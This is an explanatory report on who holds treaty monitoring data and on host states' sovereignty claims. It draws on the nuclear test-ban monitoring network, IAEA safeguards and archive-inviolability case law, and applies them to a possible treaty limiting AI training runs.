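# International custody of treaty monitoring data and the sovereignty claims of host states

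## What custody of monitoring data means, and why states dispute it

Monitoring data are records that show whether a state is complying with a treaty, such as seismograph readings, camera footage from a nuclear plant, aerial photographs and computer logs. Custody means holding the data and controlling who may read, copy, pass on or delete them. The host state is the state on whose territory the monitored facility or sensor is located. The custodian may be the host state, another state, an international body or a company. It need not own the data, just as a library may keep letters that still belong to the family that deposited them. Governments have argued for decades about who should have custody of nuclear monitoring data, and a treaty limiting artificial intelligence would raise the same dispute over monitoring data from data centres.

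A treaty limiting AI training would need records because outsiders cannot easily see what a data centre's chips are doing. The same building can train a new AI model one month and answer users' requests with an old one the next. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that depends on telling these uses apart. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, so the records would come from many places. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements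 on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explain that rivals would insist on such checks because a state that holds back alone may fall behind one that only pretends to. No such treaty exists. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs is missing, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe. How states would treat AI records can therefore only be inferred, mostly from treaties about other things.

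### Five questions inside one word

Disputes over custody run together at least five questions.

1. Where does the original sit? It may stay on a disk at the facility, go to a ministry or go abroad, and its location decides whose police can reach it.
2. Who gets copies? One custodian may hold the only set, or every member of the treaty may receive one.
3. Who may read them? A custodian can store sealed or encrypted data that it has no means of opening, and an inspector can read a file without any right to copy it.
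4. Who can stop the flow? Whoever runs the sensor and the line out of the building can switch them off, lawfully or not.
5. Who judges compliance? Holding the evidence and ruling on it are separate jobs.

Different parties can run the monitoring stations, store the data and judge what the data show. Under the treaty banning nuclear test explosions, host states own and operate the stations, so they can switch them off. A centre in Vienna stores the data and gives all members equal access to them. The treaty's protocol, published by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2023), leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event, such as whether a tremor was a nuclear explosion, to the member states rather than the centre.

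A government that objects to "foreign custody" may therefore object to only one item on the list. For example, it might let a foreign body store sealed data but refuse to hand over the key, or let inspectors read all the data on its own soil but not copy any of it.

### Why take the data out of the host's hands

The main argument for an outside custodian is that the host could falsify or withhold the data. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against states determined to hide a breach. A host with sole custody could delete the week of logs that shows a forbidden training run, or report that a disk had failed, and the other parties would have nothing to check its account against. If a copy leaves the country as the instrument records the data, later tampering with the data held in the host state achieves little.

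Holding records abroad helps protect them from later alteration. It is less useful against records that were false from the start, since a power meter with a doctored input will still transmit false readings. The test-ban treaty addresses that danger separately by requiring hosts to follow agreed procedures for authenticating station data and to give the organisation's technical staff access to check the equipment. A custodian abroad also cannot make a host keep transmitting, but it can record when the data stopped. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could presume a violation if a host refuses to cooperate, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

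The other argument concerns surveillance of the host's own population. Logs from a data centre that serves the public might show who asked a model what, and when, and a treaty could give a government the means to collect such records and a respectable reason to do so. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could "centralize information and power". Scher and colleagues admit that their own draft opens some pathways to authoritarian abuse, though they think it opens fewer than the present course of AI development does.

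Both warnings are about verification in general, and they support foreign custody less than they appear to. Under domestic law, a government with authority over a data centre can order the operator to hand over its logs, whoever holds the treaty's copy. Sending data abroad therefore protects citizens only if the treaty's instruments record something the operator would not otherwise keep and the host gets no readable copy of it. Hosts would probably resist that last condition most, because they would be exporting records they could not inspect.

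### The sovereignty claim

The opposing case is based on territory. A data centre is subject to the law of the state where it stands. That state can send in the police, summon the operator and punish a false declaration, while a foreign body can do these things only if the state grants it the power. Foreign custody also leaves the data under some state's territorial jurisdiction, because an international organisation has to keep its servers somewhere. The host can fairly ask why its records should be safer in Vienna than in its own capital.

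States have more reason to object when monitoring could expose secrets. A large data centre may do work for an army and may hold trained models, data and code that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. Although a government can expel an inspector, it cannot retrieve data that has already been copied. To address such concerns, the test-ban treaty requires verification to show "full respect for the sovereignty of States Parties" and to be as unintrusive as its purpose allows. It also gives each member the right to protect sensitive installations and to prevent the disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the treaty.

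Both points rest on consent, because a state owes treaty duties only as far as it has agreed to them. A state that consents to checks on the size of training runs has not obviously consented to a permanent foreign archive of what its computers did. A state can also withdraw its consent. A member of the test-ban treaty, for example, may leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Leaving would end its duty to send new data, but other governments would keep the copies they already had. Custody abroad can therefore outlast the agreement that justified it, and a cautious government will consider that before it signs.

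The sovereignty argument is serious, but its advocates sometimes want it to prove more than it does. Sovereignty gives a state the right to set terms for its data, but does not by itself settle whether those terms should keep every record at home. A government that agrees to send data abroad is also exercising its sovereignty. The right to protect secrets is limited too, since under the test-ban treaty a state under inspection may not invoke it to conceal a breach. That rule works as long as inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from the secret, but with AI, a single log might contain both.

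### Inviolable archives, and where the protection stops

A custodian's independence depends on the state where it is based. If Austrian police could search the servers of an organisation in Vienna, every government that sent data to the organisation would in effect be sending it to Austria. Inviolability prevents this by barring the authorities of the state where the organisation is based from searching its archives, seizing them or compelling it to disclose them. The organisation secures this protection in a headquarters or seat agreement with that state. Austria has such agreements with two Vienna-based organisations, the CTBTO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants.

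The IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959) contains the older of the two agreements, in force since March 1958. Its central provision is that the agency's archives "shall be inviolable wherever located". Archives include records, correspondence, pictures and films "belonging to or held by the IAEA". The words "held by" are important for monitoring data because they protect material that the agency holds but someone else owns. Other clauses reinforce this protection by barring Austrian officials from entering the headquarters on duty without the Director General's consent and barring Austria from intercepting the agency's official communications. Austrian law otherwise applies inside the building, but if it conflicts with a regulation the agency needs for its work, the regulation prevails. If Austria disputes the regulation, it continues to apply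 until the dispute is settled.

The CTBTO's *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2025), made with Austria, follows the same pattern but suits a data centre better, because it extends the ban on interception to computer-based and satellite communications and adds an express right to use encryption. Austria still owns the premises, which it lets for one schilling a year, but ownership gives it no right to inspect what is kept there.

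British judges have examined the limits of archive inviolability most closely in a case about an embassy, whose archives are inviolable under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), the chair of the Chagos Refugees Group wanted to rely on a cable that the American embassy in London had sent in 2009 and that WikiLeaks had later passed to newspapers. Lord Mance accepted that archives include computer disks and copies, and that a court in the receiving country may not normally admit such documents as evidence. But he would have admitted the cable because the leaked copy had probably come from the State Department or another addressee, and a copy held by an addressee was no longer part of the embassy's archive. He also reasoned that the press had spread the contents so widely that no confidentiality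 remained to protect.

If the same reasoning holds for monitoring data, the original in Vienna has protection that the copies in members' capitals lack. Those copies depend on each recipient's promise of confidentiality. The sender may still be able to keep some control, however. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, Lord Sumption thought a document could remain part of the archive because of the terms on which the mission had sent it, and Lady Hale counted confidentiality markings among such restrictions. A careful custodian would therefore send out data only on terms that ban onward transfer, meaning passing the data to anyone the host state has not agreed to.

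The House of Lords had already applied the diplomatic standard to an international organisation, rather than an embassy, in *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* (1988). The International Tin Council had become insolvent, and some of its papers had reached outsiders. Lord Bridge held that a court may not let a thief, or anyone who receives the document from the thief, use it in evidence. The council gained little from the principle, because the Lords treated the papers as supplied with its authority. They also limited the protection to cases where the recipient knew that the supplier had no authority to pass the document on. A document can therefore lose protection if it is supplied by an insider who appears to have permission. Austrian courts need not follow British decisions.

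Inviolability also depends on national authorities recognising and respecting it, as Kaiser, a lawyer at the European Central Bank, observes. For countries other than Austria, the IAEA has a separate agreement on privileges and immunities that gives the same protection to all documents the agency owns or holds. East Germany printed the agreement in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975). Even a state that accepts inviolability may cite its own security as grounds for an exception. In 1946 a Canadian court convicted a man named Rose using papers that a defector had stolen from the Soviet embassy. Lord Mance called that ruling controversial but did not rule out an exception in such extraordinary circumstances.

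Austria's promise restrains only Austrian officials, not spies. Austria's criminal code punishes espionage to the detriment of Austria, but according to a motion in the Austrian Parliament, spying on organisations such as the IAEA was not an offence. On 11 November 2026 the government announced a bill to close this gap. The bill would also raise the maximum sentence from five years to ten, according to The Straits Times' *Austria toughening espionage law to address Vienna's 'den of spies' image* (2026). News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026) reported that the bill was only then going out for review. For now, a state with data in Vienna has to rely mainly on the custodian's own security measures.

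For a host state, the most important gap is that inviolability protects the custodian from Austria but gives the host no protection against the custodian. Both organisations are immune from every form of legal process unless they waive that immunity, so a company whose secrets leaked from either one could not sue it in an Austrian court without its consent. The host must therefore rely on the treaty's confidentiality rules and the conduct of the secretariat, the permanent staff who answer to the organisation and not to their home governments, for protection against misuse.

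States have tried three ways of giving custody of monitoring data to parties other than the host state. Under the test-ban treaty, the data go to an international centre, which passes them to every member. The IAEA keeps what it learns from nuclear inspections in confidential files. Under the Open Skies Treaty, whose members photograph one another's territory from the air, states hold copies of the same images and there is no central custodian. A fourth position, opposed to all three, is that the data should stay in the host state and that foreign inspectors who need to see them should read them there.

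## The test-ban treaty: data go to an international centre and to every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its members check on one another by pooling their instruments' recordings. The shared archive is at the International Data Centre in Vienna, which is part of the treaty's organization, the CTBTO. A host state keeps its station but cannot decide which other members see the recordings.

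The stations make up the International Monitoring System, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. Three of its four techniques detect waves in the ground, the sea or the air. The fourth, radionuclide monitoring, samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, and it alone can show that an explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the count at the end of 2025. A certified facility has met the technical standards.

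| Type of facility | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic stations (sound in the sea) | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations (very low-pitched sound in the air) | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations | 73 | 80 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 307 | 337 |

The total was still 307 in July 2026, when Tonga joined. The CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) reports 188 signatories, 179 of which had ratified the treaty.

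### One reading, from Finland to every capital

The station at Lahti in Finland is one of the primary seismic stations, which must transmit without interruption. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, each reading carries a satellite time stamp and a digital signature, which is a code computed from the data with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, and the check will fail if someone has altered the reading since it was signed.

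A small dish sends the reading to a commercial satellite, which relays it to a hub on the ground, and landlines carry it to the international centre in Vienna, all within seconds. The host may also route the data through its own national data centre. It could easily interrupt the flow there, but it could not edit a reading without invalidating the signature unless it had the signing key. Auxiliary stations send data only at the Vienna centre's request.

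In Vienna, software first examines each station's data separately. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) explains the standard method, which compares the average strength of the signal over a short window with its average over a long one. If the ratio passes a set threshold, the software records the arrival of a wave. Other programs then work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same source and locate that source. The centre issues automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours, each drawing on more stations than the last. Analysts correct the results by hand and publish a Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days. The centre also scores each event by how well it fits the pattern of an earthquake or some other non-nuclear cause, so that members can set aside those that fit well.

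Radioactive traces arrive much later, because the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station. A reviewed report follows about three days after the station collects the sample. Analysts run weather models backwards to estimate where the material came from.

The centre archives all of this, and its holdings now go back about 30 years. Members access them with a secure account, usually through a national data centre, which might be an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. The CTBTO supplies a software package and training to countries that have no national data centre.

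### Who runs the stations, and who judges

Article IV, paragraph 17, of the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) places the host-run stations under the authority of the secretariat, which supervises the network and requires the stations to follow its technical manuals. The secretariat has no power to run a station against the host's will.

Under paragraph 14, members have equal access to all stored data, "both raw and processed". Paragraphs 16 to 20 of Part I of the protocol list the free services that provide this access. A member can have data forwarded automatically, search the archive, or ask for a closer study of a particular event. The CTBTO stresses that the data belong to the members, not to the centre.

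Access to raw data lets members exercise their right to make the final judgement on any event. A government that distrusts the bulletin can redo the analysis from the recordings. It can also have the centre install the government's software or apply the government's screening criteria, and the results count as that government's product. But if a member asks the centre's experts to help identify an event, their findings must be available to all the other members, so no member can use the experts for a private investigation.

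The best argument for pooling is that it protects members against the custodian as well as the host. If the centre lost or altered a reading, any member that had already downloaded it could show the difference. Rival governments can use the data's digital signatures to check that they all received the same recordings, so they do not have to trust the same analysts. Small states also benefit, because without the centre most of them would know only what the large powers chose to tell them about a suspicious tremor.

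Members have equal access to the data, but not all of them have been able to use it. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to help them do so. By the end of 2025, 17 signatories had set up or revived a national data centre under the programme, and 13 had opened or reactivated an account. For years, then, a fair number of governments had a right of access that they could not exercise. The treaty also lets members use evidence from their own satellites and other national systems, as long as they gather it lawfully, so a country with good seismologists and a large intelligence service will always have more to judge from than the shared data.

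### How open access fits with confidentiality

Under the treaty, members are entitled to all the data and hosts to confidentiality. Paragraph 9 of Article IV makes information from verification available to all members "subject to paragraph 8", which requires protection for any information about civil and military activities and facilities. Sharing is therefore the default, but the confidentiality exception, as written, is broad enough to cover much of the data.

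The test-ban treaty limits what its monitoring system collects. Under Article II, paragraph 6, the organisation may request only the information it needs for its task. The treaty's annexes list each station, so a host knows what kind of instrument it has accepted and can work out what that instrument will pick up. A state that hosts a seismometer therefore has little reason to use its right to shield sensitive sites.

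Once the data leave Vienna, Article II, paragraph 7, requires each member to treat as confidential whatever it receives in confidence, and to use it only for its rights and duties under the treaty. Article IV makes members responsible for following this rule when they use station data. Under the same article, nothing in the treaty restricts the exchange of data for scientific purposes, and the organisation has used that freedom to share data. At the end of 2025 it had 28 contracts giving researchers free access to selected data, and 22 states had signed agreements to receive data for tsunami warnings. The organisation signs these contracts itself, so a host's recordings can reach users well beyond the other governments.

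Confidentiality matters much more in on-site inspections, where a team might walk through a military area with cameras and sampling kits. The inspected state sees the draft report first. It has 48 hours to comment and to identify information it considers unrelated to the inspection and thinks should stay within the secretariat. The Director-General must accept its proposed changes "wherever possible", so the state has considerable influence over the report but no veto. The report goes to all members only after this review.

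The treaty protects station data lightly and inspectors' findings more heavily. A promise of confidentiality from 188 governments does little to protect a real secret, so a negotiator who wanted to set up a similar open archive for AI would first have to decide whether a data centre's logs are more like station data or inspectors' findings.

### A system that runs before its treaty does

The treaty is not in force. All 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine have not ratified: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt, according to Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone*.

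Article IV obliges "each State Party" to provide data from its stations, but the treaty has not yet taken effect and so has no parties. Under the treaty, states therefore provide data voluntarily. The body in Vienna is legally a preparatory commission with a provisional secretariat, and it runs the network as a trial. Signatories already have full access to the data, including those that have not ratified the treaty, such as the United States and China.

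Separate agreements with host states fill part of the gap by regulating matters such as maintenance and upgrades and recognising the commission's privileges and immunities. Of the 89 hosts, 50 had signed one by the end of 2025, and 42 of these agreements were in force. If a host's stations stop sending data, as some in Russia and China have at times, the host breaks no treaty duty to transmit, and the Executive Council that would take up the matter does not yet exist.

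Data can also stop arriving when a host has not withheld them. The communications network was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, below its 99.5% target, mostly because of long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. Rodents also sometimes eat the cables. Hosts must pay the running costs of auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries struggle to do. Two such stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025. That year, the European Union and several governments were paying to keep stations of this kind running. An AI treaty that presumed a violation when data stopped, as Baker and colleagues suggest for hosts that refuse to cooperate, would need a way to distinguish refusal from an ordinary outage.

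### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno added that China had tried to hide its testing by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The international centre held recordings from the morning of the alleged test.

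The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, responded on the day of the speech in a statement published by the CTBTO (2026). He said the system had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding. He also said the system could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

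On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the alleged test took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of 2.75. In a second statement the same day, also published by the CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the system had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. He said both were far below the 500-tonne level and their cause could not be assessed with confidence "with this data alone".

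The two statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread as a finding that no test had taken place. Below about 500 tonnes, the system may detect a tremor without being able to identify its cause. It was true that nothing looked like a nuclear test on that day, but this was weak evidence that there had been none.

A muffled test would fall well inside this blind range. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock of the kind found at Lop Nur, China's test site, could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. According to the report, however, a tester could not be sure in advance how well the muffling would work. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, also found a small signal from the region at 9:18. It had some features of an explosion, but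 an earthquake can show them too, particularly when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

The archive did establish that something had shaken the ground at the time the Americans gave, and it limited how large an unmuffled explosion could have been. It also meant that the argument was about recordings made more than five years before the public accusation. China could examine them as easily as the United States could, so neither had to take the other's word for what they contained.

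Keeping the raw data also lets analysts look later for events that the official bulletin missed, as Kitov's study shows. The bulletin's only event for a wide area around Lop Nur on 21 to 23 June 2020 came at 10:38 on the 22nd, more than an hour after the alleged test, and Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for that test. The bulletin left out the two small events of 9:18, as expected, since Kitov estimates that it is complete in this region only above about magnitude 4. If the centre had kept its finished bulletins and discarded the raw data, Floyd would have had nothing to look up in February 2026. An AI treaty that stored only summaries, such as a monthly certificate that no run had exceeded the limit, would not allow this kind of later check.

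The archive could not show what caused the tremors, and no change in custody would have altered that. The treaty allows for an on-site inspection in such cases. A member may request one based on the system's data or its own intelligence. The suspected state has 72 hours to provide an explanation, and the Executive Council decides whether the inspection goes ahead. Inspectors may then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension. A single inspection could not have covered both of the locations that Floyd gave for the two events, because they are almost 60 kilometres apart and an inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction.

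Nobody can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, so the organisation can only practise. It held an exercise in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Floyd said in an interview that Russian experts were taking part (Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). The United States has blown up conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

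The dispute remains open. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in an October speech, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that the data on the event were inconclusive and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites in the meantime. The shared recordings narrowed the dispute to a question that only access to the site could answer, but they did not stop the United States from making the accusation or President Trump from threatening to resume American tests.

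### Why pooling costs hosts so little

A host risks little by sharing seismic data with 188 governments, because ground motion reveals little apart from explosions and earthquakes. Kitov's study gives a rough idea of how much it reveals. Kitov took the recorded waveforms of 76 known events in the region and searched for fainter signals of the same shape, from events too weak for the bulletin. The search found 30 events in three days, which analysts have yet to review. Twenty of them occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, and Kitov concludes from the timing that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. A foreign government could therefore learn from the archive when mines in north-western China blast, but not what they produce, who works there or what their documents say.

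Radionuclide stations are somewhat more revealing, because reactors and medical isotope plants also release radioactive xenon. Even so, most other uses of the system's data, such as tracking whales and warning of tsunamis, are harmless or welcome.

Hosts would also gain little by keeping the data to themselves. Seismic waves cross borders, and the network is designed to have at least three primary stations within about 2,200 kilometres of any point on land. If a state switched off its own station, measurements of an explosion on its territory would be less precise, but stations in neighbouring countries would still record the shock. Locating a weak tremor usually takes readings from several stations, so each member also receives more from the shared data than it contributes.

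Data-centre records have these properties to a lesser degree. A log of chip activity stays in the building unless someone exports it. It can be very informative without other countries' logs, and it may record the work that the host most wants to hide. If such logs went into an archive like the one in Vienna, the host's rivals would receive information they could not easily get otherwise.

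## Nuclear safeguards: an international agency holds the data in confidence

A nuclear plant's records resemble a data centre's logs more closely than seismic recordings do. The plant's records can show how much plutonium a country has, where it keeps the material and how a commercial process works. Sharing them with every government would help competitors, thieves and any state that wanted a bomb. The IAEA therefore keeps the records confidential, and its staff read them and give other governments only their conclusions.

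The agency's checks, known as safeguards, aim to detect in good time any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires only members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Joining the agency does not oblige a state to admit inspectors. The state has to consent, usually by signing a safeguards agreement, as Rockwood explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013). Most agreements follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Many states have also signed an additional protocol, based on a second model, which gives the agency more information and wider access.

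Safeguards applied in 192 states by July 2026, according to the IAEA evaluator Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*. By the IAEA's count, its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked. Inspectors also collected nearly 1,000 samples, and the agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

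### What the agency collects

Most of the work is bookkeeping. Each plant consists, for accounting purposes, of one or more material balance areas, and the host reports what enters and leaves each of them. From time to time the operator takes stock of what is physically there and inspectors verify the result. The agency then calculates:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

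Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. The books show 510 kg. If the stocktaking finds only 508.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. The model agreement requires the agency to state this figure together with its limits of accuracy. If measurement errors could total 2 kg in either direction, there may be no shortfall, or someone may have removed as much as 3.5 kg.

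Because accounts leave that kind of doubt, paragraph 29 of the model agreement adds containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved a fuel cask. Together they give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody moved or changed anything between inspections. If the record has a gap, the inspectors may have to measure everything again.

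The host also provides design information, which the agency uses to decide where to put its instruments and what to measure. Under paragraph 8, the agency may require only the minimum it needs, and a host can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive designs inside the country so that the designs don't have to be sent to Vienna. Under paragraph 46, the host can also protect a trade secret by asking for a special balance area around the sensitive step in a process. The agency can then measure what enters and leaves that area without studying the step itself. An AI treaty could treat a secret workload similarly, by metering its chips and electricity to estimate the size of the run.

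States with an additional protocol declare more, including fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, development plans and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also ask to visit places outside the declared plants, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, and may take photographs and environmental samples there.

The model agreement also limits how much time inspectors can spend at a plant. If the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, routine inspections may take at most 30 × √E person-days a year. E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are the same as ordinary kilograms. The limit is therefore 600 person-days for a plant with 400 kg of plutonium and 1,200 for one with 1,600 kg. A government can calculate this limit before it signs. But the formula covers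 only inspectors' time, so a camera can record all year without counting toward the limit. An AI treaty that relied mainly on instruments would need to limit the data themselves, for example by specifying which fields a log may contain and how often a sensor may take a reading.

### One camera image, from the plant to the agency

In a country with an additional protocol, a camera above a pool of used fuel is an "Agency" device under Article 14 of the model protocol, whereas a test-ban station belongs to its host state. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) adds that host states must protect the agency's equipment and data against search, requisition and confiscation. The host's police therefore may not search or seize the camera, even though it is in the host's plant.

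The camera may transmit its images with no inspector present. Article 14 obliges the host to permit and protect these transmissions to the agency's headquarters or a regional office. After consulting the host, the agency may use satellite links and other international systems that are not in use in the country, so the images need not pass through a government-run network. Transmission must take "due account" of commercially sensitive information and of designs the host regards as particularly sensitive, which gives the host grounds to object to a camera angle that reveals either.

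Once the image reaches Vienna, it is part of the agency's inviolable archive. The same is true at a regional office if the country concerned has accepted the agency's agreement on privileges and immunities.

Article 14 does not specify who may hold the key to an encrypted image, or whether the host gets a copy of the image. The agency and the host can address both points in their Subsidiary Arrangements, the working rules for each country, and either side can require these rules to specify the details of transmission. The model agreement entitles the host to inspection results and to copies of the agency's inventory of the host's nuclear material, but does not entitle it to the images.

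Both questions would be harder to leave open in an AI treaty. A host that could read every outgoing record could make sure no secrets left with it, but would also learn exactly what the instrument missed. A digital signature like the one on test-ban data would expose any tampering, but would not keep the host from learning those blind spots. Negotiators might accept that risk for logs that could contain trade secrets, though it would hardly be justified for a picture of a fuel pool.

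Only states with an additional protocol have accepted Article 14. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force on 30 June 2025. In the other 47, the agency has to arrange remote transmission on some other basis or have inspectors collect the recordings in person. An agency-owned camera is of little use without the host's cooperation, as when Iran withheld recordings.

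### The promise of confidentiality

Under the test-ban treaty, members share data unless there is a reason not to. Paragraph 5 of the model safeguards agreement makes confidentiality the default instead. It requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. The agency may not publish anything it learns from safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions.

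The first exception lets the agency give specific information to the Board of Governors, its 35-state executive body, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as much as the agency needs to do its job. The second lets the agency publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

The need-to-know rule applies inside the agency as well as outside it. Under earlier safeguards rules from the 1960s, staff could disclose a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues whom the Director General had authorised to receive it for their work.

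Article 15 of the model protocol goes further and requires a "stringent regime" of protection, which the Board must approve and periodically review. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, confidentiality terms in staff employment, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The IAEA's guidance describes the regime as a comprehensive system of classification and access controls. It refers readers to a 2010 Board briefing on the information security programme, which is available to member states on the GovAtom site. A company whose processes are described in the agency's files may therefore have to ask its government how those files are protected.

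Article 15 requires confidentiality terms for staff but does not itself specify how long these must last after someone leaves. The agency can cancel a former inspector's password, but the inspector will still remember confidential information, and many former inspectors will go home to governments or companies that would find it useful. An AI custodian would face a worse version of this problem, because a trained engineer might learn a valuable idea about how to train a model from a few pages of code.

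Hosts have some say over which inspectors enter the country. The agency must tell them the name, qualifications and nationality of every inspector it proposes. If the host objects, the agency has to propose someone else, although it can refer repeated refusals to the Board if they obstruct inspections. A host can use this right to keep out a rival's nationals. It has no such veto over the analysts in Vienna who later read what the inspectors collected.

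Article 15 sets no penalty for a leak and leaves the procedures to the regime that the Board approves. Under the model agreement, a host that believed the agency had broken its promise could also ask the Board to consider the matter, and the host could take part in the discussion. If negotiations failed, it could demand arbitration by a panel of three. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose the third. If either side has named nobody after 30 days, the president of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment. The panel's decision binds both sides, and international law governs claims for damage caused by safeguards.

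Arbitration gives the host state some protection despite the agency's immunity from Austrian courts, but only the state can bring a case, so a company would have to persuade its government to do so. The host would also have to show that the agency was the source of the leak, which is difficult when the host's own officials and the plant's staff knew the same secret. Several governments have alleged leaks, but arbitration could at best compensate them after the secret was out.

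Military secrets are treated differently, because paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state temporarily withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its commitments allow, such as powering a submarine. The state must make clear that the material will not go into weapons, and it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. The agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement must not involve "classified knowledge of the military activity". Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. In June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, said in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) that the agency was consulting Australia about such an arrangement for Australia's naval programme.

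Armies would probably want a similar exemption from inspection for chips. A state could declare that it would use a certain number of chips for military work for two years and ask inspectors to stay away. Inspectors can weigh and analyse uranium when it comes back, but a chip that has spent two years on a forbidden training run looks like any other used chip. The exemption would therefore be a far larger loophole in an AI treaty than it is in nuclear safeguards.

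### What other governments see

The agency regularly reports to the host state on that state's own case, but it discloses much less to the rest of the world. The table below lists the main disclosures under the model texts and the agency's guidance.

| Recipient | What the agency discloses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Result of each inspection | Within 60 days |
| Host state | Conclusions from a verified stocktaking | Within 60 days of the end of that month |
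| Host state | Inventory of its nuclear material | Twice a year |
| Host state with an additional protocol | Outcome of any follow-up on questions or inconsistencies | Within 30 days of establishing the result |
| Board of Governors | Safeguards Implementation Report, covering all states | Yearly |
| Public | Approximate totals of material and a list of facilities | If the Board decides and the state agrees |

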